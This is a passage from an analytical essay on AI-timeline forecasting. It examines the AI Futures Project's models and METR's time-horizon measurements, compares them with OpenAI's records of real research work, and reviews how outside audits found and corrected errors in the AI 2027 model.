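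The doubling time is based on two surveys of Anthropic staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold over that period, doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

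Kokotajlo argues that even if staff exaggerate, the growth rate is about right unless they now exaggerate much more than before. But the 2025 figure of 1.25x is so close to 1x that a small error matters. If the true figure was 1.5x, the doubling time before any correction for Mythos would be 2.7 months instead of two. The surveys also differed, since the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

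A reader of the August update questioned whether any speed-up, however large, shows that a company could do without its engineers. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and only people can do the rest. Engineers would then work 20 times as fast, but the company could finish nothing without them. In the AI Futures Model, unlike in Kwa's, AI eventually learns to do the last 5% too, so 20x is a sensible threshold only for someone who accepts that assumption.

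With Kokotajlo's inputs, the full model gave a median of about December 2027, five months earlier than the three-parameter version's. The date varies much more between forecasters. The final medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for his colleague Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

### The revenue anchor

The full model has three ways of setting the Automated Coder threshold, which the AI Futures Project calls "anchors". For the revenue anchor, the forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to the ECI. They then guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and set the threshold at the capability level where the curve reaches that revenue.

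So far, annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. In August the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue would grow tenfold a year if the relationship held. The forecasters expect a slowdown and assume that revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year. If the Automated Coder corresponded to 20 times today's revenue, for example, it would be 16 months away at tenfold growth and 22 months away at fivefold growth.

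A forecast that ties revenue to capabilities instead of the calendar can change if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. Revenue is also much easier to measure than uplift. But revenue is less closely connected to the milestone. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its computing power to serve customers, or by raising its profit margin, without its AI getting any better at coding. No past example shows what a company with an Automated Coder would earn, either. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, mainly because its threshold is less uncertain.

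### Whether agreement between the anchors is evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident.

The agreement among the three dates is some evidence for them, because revenue, time horizons and staff surveys are different measurements. If revenue had stopped growing, for example, the revenue anchor would have given a much later date. But the dates aren't independent. They all depend on the same projections of effective compute, and each needs a threshold that Kokotajlo had to choose by intuition. In April he had already published a median of mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records. Someone who expects the Automated Coder around then will tend to find a threshold plausible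 if AI could reach it by that time.

Shared errors make agreement much less informative. Suppose each anchor's date has a standard deviation of 18 months, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average of the three dates is

18 × √((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3)

If the errors in the three dates are uncorrelated, the uncertainty in their average is about 10 months, so averaging removes much of the uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.8, it is almost 17 months, hardly less than for a single anchor. The correlation also pulls the three dates closer together, so they would agree closely even if all of them were wrong.

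The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. In a stronger test, a different person would set the inputs for each anchor without knowing the others' dates. Kokotajlo also mentions a fourth method, stretching the AI 2027 schedule to match the actual pace of progress. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The pace comes partly from measurements, but Kokotajlo helped write the schedule.

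In November, Lifland and colleagues compared a larger set of methods for forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone that ends the AI Futures Model's second stage.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings for November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research keeps rising faster with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
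| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-ups reported by staff keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The detailed model gives the earliest date, partly because it includes further acceleration from AI. But such rapid progress was very unlikely under the model, so the runs that remain have unusual combinations of inputs. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date moved later. The simple methods don't depend on unusual runs, but like the detailed model they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. If METR's estimate or the staff polls are too high, several of these dates are too early.

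## Do the measurements capture the progress being forecast?

All the models, whether they have three parameters or 33, start from measurements of current AI, so a flaw in the measurements affects every forecast. Time horizon matters most, because forecasters have relied on it more than on any other input. METR may measure it imprecisely, and even a precise time horizon on test tasks may poorly predict how AI performs on real work.

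### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and times them. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

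Each AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. If t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the formula that METR (2026) gives can be rearranged as

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are one to one, a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so

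80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio for Claude Mythos Preview. If β is 0.58, the ratio is an eleventh, as for Claude Opus 4.5. A forecast that starts from an 80% horizon therefore depends on two fitted numbers, h and β, and is affected by errors in both.

An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result, compared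 with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, which is a reason to doubt arguments like Lifland's about coders who get 100 attempts.

### Why the old tasks ran out

Lee gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5 to 66 hours. No task in METR's set took people more than 30 hours, so the top of the range is more than twice the length of the longest task.

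METR gets the range by drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve to each sample. To find where success falls to 50%, it needs tasks that the AI often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026), so some samples include very few failures on long tasks. The fitted curve can then cross 50% far beyond the longest task. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the difference between 5 and 66 hours equals 13 months of progress.

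Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the range. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted slope gentler, and the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

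Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to seven hours and 11 minutes when the publicly available tasks were left out. Almost all of this drop came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The human timings are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest listed task lengths are the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest AIs. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

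Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons, and many raised the 80% horizons, at most doubling them. If a measured 80% horizon is half the true value, a forecast based on it will be late by one doubling, or about four months. That error is small compared with the disagreements about what horizon would be enough to replace an engineer.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Replacing the test tasks is expensive. For example, timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded.

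METR's new set in November had longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that public AIs usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. The 27-hour horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers, and the results were much weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

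The Automated Coder depends mostly on the first kind of task, and the later stages of the AI Futures Model depend more on the second. But forecasters can't estimate a growth rate from a test on which every AI scores zero. AI would score zero whether it was one year or ten years away from designing a useful evaluation.

METR has also tried a measure called the expenditure horizon, which does not depend on pass marks. It is the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AIs could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved gains of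 about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

This measure detects small improvements and includes the cost of computing power, which time horizon leaves out. But so far it covers only one task, on which people had already made dozens of improvements, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

Forecasters who count doublings assume that each one represents a similar amount of progress, or that the amount changes in a regular way. METR fits its curve on the related assumption that doubling a task's length always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without this assumption. They let the relationship between length and difficulty bend, with the same bend for every AI, and tested the resulting model on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It predicted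 success better than a straight-line model on all 12 of their measures.

Researchers found that longer tasks are fairly steadily more difficult over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose time horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

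The leading 80% horizons of 2025, from 15 to 27 minutes, fell in this flat stretch. A small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot there, so a trend fitted to those points could be too steep for longer tasks. But the 80% horizon then grew faster, reaching about four hours with Mythos. The flat stretch doesn't explain this faster growth, because most of the increase was above 30 minutes, where longer tasks are harder.

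Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. When they gave each AI an ability score without converting it into human time, the rescaled scores almost exactly matched METR's original line. METR's trend therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours, which the old set did not include. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier, which amounts to predicting another flat stretch in difficulty, this time for tasks that take weeks to months. Checking this prediction would require tasks of that length.

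Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that claiming AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmark scores can rank two systems, but a small step in score could be a large step in ability, or the reverse.

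If an AI scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, its progress looks steady. But if its true ability is the square of its score, that ability rose from 100 to 400 to 900, so progress is accelerating. Both scales rank the three versions in the same order. Claims of acceleration, including the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's internal index, therefore depend partly on the choice of scale.

Time horizon partly avoids the problem, because a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour task however ability is defined. Lewis is right that a doubled horizon doesn't mean AI is twice as capable. But a forecaster can predict when AI will do ten-hour tasks without knowing how much more capable it will be, as long as the past relationship between dates and horizons continues. Lewis's objection is stronger against the next step, choosing a horizon that represents a whole job.

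### Objections to the tasks and the testers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark is almost useless for judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He writes that the tasks are unrealistic because a program can score them all, the AI never has to work or compete with others, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR had itself listed these differences from real work and rated its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no AI in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

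He is even more critical of how METR measured the time people take to do the tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and had only 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks in its main group, or about three per task. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work.

METR offered bonuses for success and speed. These gave people who expected to finish first a strong reason to hurry, but everyone else still earned more by taking longer. If the rate is $100 an hour and people take four hours on average, then under the rules Witkin describes, anyone who succeeds gets a $200 bonus and the fastest person gets another $400. Someone who finishes first in two hours earns $800. Someone who succeeds but doesn't finish first earns $600 for taking four hours and $800 for taking six.

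METR replies on its website that it asked people to work as quickly as possible, and that they had about five years of relevant experience on average. It agrees that its task lengths are probably longer than a professional who already knows the project would need, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. METR also agrees that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. Thompson recounts that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has complained that people are "reading too much into the graph".

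These objections are reasons not to take a time horizon literally, but they matter less for the trend. If slow work and unfamiliar projects made every task seem three times as long as it should, correcting the error would delay a forecast by 1.6 doublings, or less than six months at the current pace. The growth rate would change only if the error varied with task length.

Witkin also suspects that AIs have memorised some of the answers, since about a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on have public solutions. Public tasks make up about 15% of METR's revised set, and when METR left them out, most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the long-term trend, though it could affect the results of individual models.

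The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, granted that some of METR's graph made sense, but warned that an intriguing graph doesn't necessarily mean very much. A common complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. One reader of Marcus's later essay on the graph argued that this rate is transformative for a developer who checks the output and keeps the good results, but a disaster if the output goes straight to customers. The reader thought unsupervised commercial use would require a success rate of 95% to 99.9%.

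Under METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1 has a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about one minute. These figures are rough because the curve fits poorly on very easy tasks, which AIs sometimes fail for no obvious reason. METR explains that measuring even a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates because the trends at 50% and 80% have been similar to each other.

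Time horizon is also harder to apply outside software. METR found that it grew at similar rates in other fields, from very different starting levels. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success. One, by METR, covered tasks that involve understanding videos, and the other, by another group, covered a wide range of paid work. If longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI, a longer time horizon doesn't show much about its ability.

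### OpenAI's records of real work

AI companies can also check how often AI completes the work their staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how many research tasks its agents completed on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of task. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

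METR's formula can convert the figures in the table into rough time horizons. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, it gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two hours and 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks.

At an 80% success rate, the fitted curve became flatter between March and October, so the horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of about 19 months. This result is less reliable because it depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table. But the same records can support a claim of fast or slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

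### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his calculation, horizons on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, and those in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times as long. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

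Part of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons using a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling, which gives almost nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The 80% horizon METR measured for Mythos was about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure.

METR's task lengths are also times for people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's may be times for its own researchers, who know the code. If so, OpenAI's times need converting before the two sets are compared. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold, which could reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold.

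The choice of tasks also differs. METR gives every AI the same set, while OpenAI's researchers decide each month which tasks to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement since March. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring jobs with a 79% success rate and the rest were coding jobs with a 25% success rate, the overall rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the AI. The overall rate can also understate improvement if researchers respond to better AI by giving it harder tasks of the same length.

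METR counts an attempt as a success if it passes an automatic check, which leaves out much of what makes work usable. AI did substantially worse in METR's follow-up research, which judged the work as a whole. TechRadar reports that work from OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. These findings support Naam's view that a real gap remains even when the task lengths are comparable.

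Some real tasks also fail because the request was unclear or a tool was broken. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of the allowance. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, the AI must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is then a sixteenth, instead of a quarter, of the 50% horizon for the tasks that can be done.

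Allowing for impossible tasks also makes progress look faster. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible in both March and October, the 50% horizon on the remaining tasks doubled about every four months, close to METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon on those tasks rose from about 17 to 34 minutes, doubling in a little over seven months instead of 19. Impossible tasks could explain much of the slow growth at 80%, though not all.

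The measurements also differ in how much human help they allow. METR's agents work alone, and OpenAI's November figures count only what agents completed on their own. But in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may fail a test that allows no help and still save a researcher hours. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than have a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae.

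Unaided success is the better guide to the Automated Coder, since that milestone requires a company to manage without human engineers, but it is a worse guide to coding uplift, which includes the benefit of agents that people supervise. Naam's comparison gives good reason to think that AI is less reliable at real work than its METR horizon suggests, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. His evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because it depends on the 80% horizon and covers only four months. The Google data covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

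### What the gap does to a forecast

If real-work horizons are shorter than test horizons by a constant factor, k, a forecaster can keep the growth rate and add

delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Lifland's 20-fold increase in the AI 2027 threshold, from six months to ten years, already covers most of this. Raising the threshold 33-fold instead would add less than three months to the forecast. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half left much less room for such a gap, so his forecast would move by more.

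If the gap is growing, the delay is longer for later milestones. The table shows when AI would reach a horizon of one work month (167 hours) from different starting points in autumn 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches one work month |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 50%: 27 hours | 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 50%: 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 50%: 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 |
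| OpenAI's tasks at 80%: 16 minutes | 3.6 months | July 2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 80%: 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

Starting from OpenAI's 50% horizon instead of METR's moves the date by less than a year. At 80% success, the growth rate moves it by about 12 years. Seven months of data from one company can't establish such slow growth, and assuming that 15% of tasks are impossible brings the date forward from 2041 to 2031. But growth is slower at 80% than at 50% either way, which is a reason to question METR's expectation that horizons at high success rates will follow a similar trend.

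OpenAI could narrow this range with records it already keeps. It could publish success rates for tasks shorter than two hours, so that readers can find the 80% horizon without extrapolating. It could also weight each month's results to the same mix of work, so that changes in what researchers delegate aren't mistaken for changes in the AI.

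## What checks should a model pass before its dates are used?

Even with perfect measurements, a model can give a wrong date because of a mistake in its equations or code. Readers can look for such mistakes without waiting for the milestone. In 2025, two outsiders, titotal and Peter Johnson, did this for the AI 2027 timelines model. Johnson ran altered versions of the code and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. Most of their tests would work on any model of this kind.

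### Comparing the text with the code

The simplest check is whether the program calculates what the write-up describes. titotal found that the RE-Bench stage failed this check, because the simulation used date ranges the forecasters had entered by hand instead of the published curve fit. Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, thought mid-to-late 2025 was most likely, which is earlier than the fit's 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027.

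AI Futures Project replied that the fit had informed the forecasters' judgement, and added a sentence to the write-up to say so. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, defended using a calculation as a starting point for judgement, though he thought Jurkovic's range unreasonably fast. titotal made a mistake too. He at first accused AI Futures Project of leaving the typed-in ranges out of the write-up, but they were in one of its tables, and he withdrew the charge.

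The other mismatch involved a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%. No version of the model had produced the curve, which Lifland confirmed by plotting it against real runs. AI Futures Project later found that the code that drew the graph had also mistakenly made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

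This mattered because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had plotted new AI systems on the graph and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast. The match did not test the model, because the model's real runs had lower horizons in 2025 than the published curve. AI Futures Project apologised, but argued that the mistake had understated its case, since the new systems would have been above the model's real path. That would have been evidence for faster progress, but also a sign that the model's path was wrong.

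### Running the model backwards

A backcast uses a model's forecasting equations to calculate the past. titotal ran the time-horizon method back to 2022 with Jurkovic's middle inputs and found that AI progress should have been 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

The cause was the model's rule for research speed, v₀ × (v₁ ÷ v₀)^p, where v₀ is the speed now, v₁ the speed at the Superhuman Coder and p the fraction of the distance covered. Lifland had meant to apply it only to AI's contribution, which is the speed minus one:

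speed = 1 + (v₀ − 1) × ((v₁ − 1) ÷ (v₀ − 1))^p

For past dates, p is negative. The first formula then gives speeds below 1, as if early AI tools had slowed researchers down, while the second levels off at 1. The formulas also differ for future dates. With Lifland's middle values of 1.1 now and 8.5 at the milestone, the research speed halfway there is 3.06 under the first formula and 1.87 under the second.

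In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms, which AI speeds up, and half from computing power, which it doesn't. If the milestone would take 60 months without AI's help, the first formula shortens that to 31 months and the second to 39. In the full simulation, correcting the formula moved the median date nine months later.

AI Futures Project then checked the corrected rule against estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research, and the two roughly matched. But the estimates came from six people who had all worked on the forecast or were connected with the project. No measurements of the speed-up exist for those years, so the check shows only that the model agrees with what those six people believe.

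The time-horizon backcast can be compared with real data, and correcting the formula changed which curve looked better. Before the correction, the runs with a constant doubling time fitted METR's record fairly well and the runs with shrinking doubling times fitted it badly. Afterwards, the shrinking runs fitted well, while the constant runs fitted the three earliest AI systems worse and those since 2024 better. The constant runs had looked good because two errors partly cancelled. Their doubling time of 4.5 months is too short for most of METR's record, but the faulty formula made past progress in the model too slow.

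The project admits that the good fit of the shrinking runs is largely luck, because nobody had tried a backcast before publication. If Lifland had run one, he would have found the error. Backcasts are more useful for finding such mistakes than for choosing between curves, because several curves fit the data about equally well.

Zvi and titotal disagree about how closely a model should match the past. Zvi argues that faster-than-exponential growth is a prediction about the future, so nobody should expect the equations to work backwards unless the modeller designed them to. titotal had already argued that 2025 is not a special year, and that someone who started the simulation in 2022 should have got the same answer about relative speeds. titotal's standard is better for a rule that is meant to describe the present as well as the future. A modeller who expects a change later can write it into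 the equations, and readers can then ask why it happens at that point.

### Changing the inputs

A model's forecast should also change sensibly when its inputs change. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds 36 doublings, which would take over 13 years at 4.5 months each. Yet the most likely arrival date for the Superhuman Coder was still the middle of 2026, and according to Zvi, the altered model gave a 5.8% chance that it would arrive in 2025.

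The median moved from 2027 to 2035, but the peak stayed where it was because the runs in which each doubling is shorter than the last have a built-in time limit. The authors would lengthen the first doubling to match the lower start. Zvi adds that the effects behind the acceleration make sense only once AI can do tasks that take at least a few minutes, so the model breaks if it starts below that level. He still thinks the test was worthwhile, because pushing a model until it gives a silly answer is a good way to learn how it works.

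A more realistic change points to the same weakness. Suppose METR's 15 minutes should have been four, which Zvi considers possible under a strict standard. The AI then needs 1.9 more doublings. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the date moves almost nine months later. With shrinking doublings and Lifland's ten-year threshold, this nearly fourfold error in the starting measurement moves the date by only about six weeks.

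Another way to test a model is to remove one of its parts. Johnson removed the shrinking doubling times from the time-horizon method, then ran it with and without the research speed-up from AI. He concluded that the speed-up largely determined the results, and that the shrinking doubling times had made its effect hard to see. The table shows why. It uses Lifland's middle inputs and the published formula to calculate the time from March 2025 to a ten-year horizon, before the small adjustments for cost and release dates.

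| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI's help in research | 73 months | 37 months |
| With AI's help in research | 38 months | 19 months |

The baseline is 19 months. Removing AI's help adds 18 months and removing the shrinkage adds 19, but removing both adds 54, well above the sum of 37. A sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time would therefore understate each assumption's importance. In his note for METR, Kwa similarly writes that in his own model, pushing 99% automation of AI research past 2036 would take both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

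Lifland replied, in a passage Zvi quotes, that someone who rejects the assumption that doubling times shrink but accepts the rest of the model should still give a Superhuman Coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. So only the claim that 2027 was likely, rather than just possible, depended on that assumption.

### Ranges for the influential inputs

The original code treated the 10% shrinkage as a fixed value. Adding a range moved the median by only a month, but a missing range usually affects the spread of dates more than the median. Readers need the spread to judge how seriously to take an early or late date.

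A very wide range for an input can also cause problems. Johnson objected to the log-normal distributions that the benchmark-and-gaps method used for doubling times because he thought they gave too much weight to extremely fast growth. He later narrowed the objection to one input, the doubling time once AI has saturated RE-Bench, which had an 80% range of half a month to 18 months. Another distribution with the same average and variance gave almost the same range, so the main problem was the width of the range rather than the choice of a log-normal distribution.

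The time-horizon stage of that method has five doublings. They take 15 months at the middle doubling time of three months, but ten weeks at half a month, and one run in ten draws a doubling time shorter than half a month. Widening a range to be cautious can therefore make very early dates more likely, so a forecaster should check what the ends of the range would mean in practice.

A model's ranges also cover only the quantities it includes. titotal listed several that AI 2027 left out, including the supply of training data, regulation and total investment. AI Futures Project agreed that the model somewhat understated the uncertainty, and said its forecasters allowed for this when they adjusted the output.

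### Predictions that come due early

A model whose only prediction is a date years away can't be tested until it is too late to help. The AI 2027 model calculated time horizons for every month along the way, and AI Futures Project gives this as one reason to build such models. But its authors published an illustrative curve instead of the model's own path, so readers couldn't compare its monthly predictions with new measurements.

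Even a published path needs a clear starting date. Otherwise, a forecaster can choose one after seeing the result and make the same AI system support either slow or fast progress. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 26 minutes, 0.8 doublings above that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's starting point. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February gives a doubling time of seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. Counting from the start of April, when the simulation began, gives a little over five months. AI Futures Project got four months because it counted one month too few.

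The group's next model was easier to check. Its simulations begin in 2012, so every run includes a backcast, and a web app lets readers change the inputs and see the whole path. The next section takes up the separate question of how the predictions in the AI 2027 story turned out.

### How far the corrections moved the date

The fixes, most of which addressed problems that titotal and Johnson had raised, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. His May 2025 revision accounts for the first 18 months of that shift and the corrected formula for the other nine. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

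The median date moved from 28 months after the April 2025 publication to 55 months after it, roughly doubling the wait. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from 55% to 30%, which cut the odds almost threefold. To change the odds that much, new evidence would have to be nearly three times as likely if the early date was wrong as if it was right. Most of this change came from reworking the model rather than from news about AI.

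A correction this large shows that the first median did not reliably summarize the evidence the authors had at the time. It doesn't show that the forecast was worthless, since the corrected model still gave 2027 a substantial chance and the new median was well inside Lifland's original 80% range of 2025 to 2039. But that range allowed for uncertain inputs and not for faulty equations, so it was wide enough partly by luck. Lifland's all-things-considered median of 2030 held up better because he had moved it later in case the model contained mistakes.

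AI Futures Project calls such corrections normal in a young field. One of its examples is a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Sanders assumed that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power than running GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high. Another example is the ten-year shift in Davidson's takeoff model. If large corrections are normal, readers should expect the first dates from any new model to move by years, possibly in either direction.

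The direction of the errors found in a model may depend on who checks it. Both titotal and Johnson thought the AI 2027 dates were too early, and people tend to check a calculation harder when they dislike the answer. An equally determined critic who thought the dates were too late might have found different mistakes. The interpolation error was real regardless of who found it, but the errors that sceptics find are not a fair sample of all the errors in a model.

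### What open code and paid error reports show

The forecasters made the audit possible by publishing their code, which was only about 300 lines long. They also offered to pay for criticism, and gave titotal and Johnson $500 each. Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors before publication. The group later corrected its write-up and added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. Despite his objections, Johnson praised the group for engaging with critics.

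A referee without the published code would probably have missed the mistake. The write-up contained almost no equations, and AI Futures Project concedes that it was too imprecise to show which formula Lifland had intended. Closed models may contain errors just as large, so the known errors in AI 2027 are not evidence that it was worse than forecasts nobody could inspect. Zvi thinks most other forecasts would fail faster under the same scrutiny.

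The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for his view that arguments about AI doom need traditional peer review. Zvi answered that the critique was peer review, and that it had worked. The critique did find the errors, but only after AI 2027 had reached a mass audience. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and looked into it only because it kept spreading. An obscure model may never get this kind of review, even if officials are using it.

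### Checks that remain hard

Some parts of a model are hard to test against past data. Kwa doubts that a backcast of his model is feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. In his equations, if AI could do 5% of research tasks, research would speed up by between 0.5% and 2%, depending on how much extra labour helps. No record of AI progress is precise enough to detect a change that small, so a model with the wrong feedback loop would fit the years before 2025 as well as a model with the right one.

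Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. titotal's 2025 audit of one model is an exception, but titotal did it in spare time and warned that it might contain mistakes. By contrast, weather forecasting and macroeconomics have competing research groups and decades of past forecasts to learn from.

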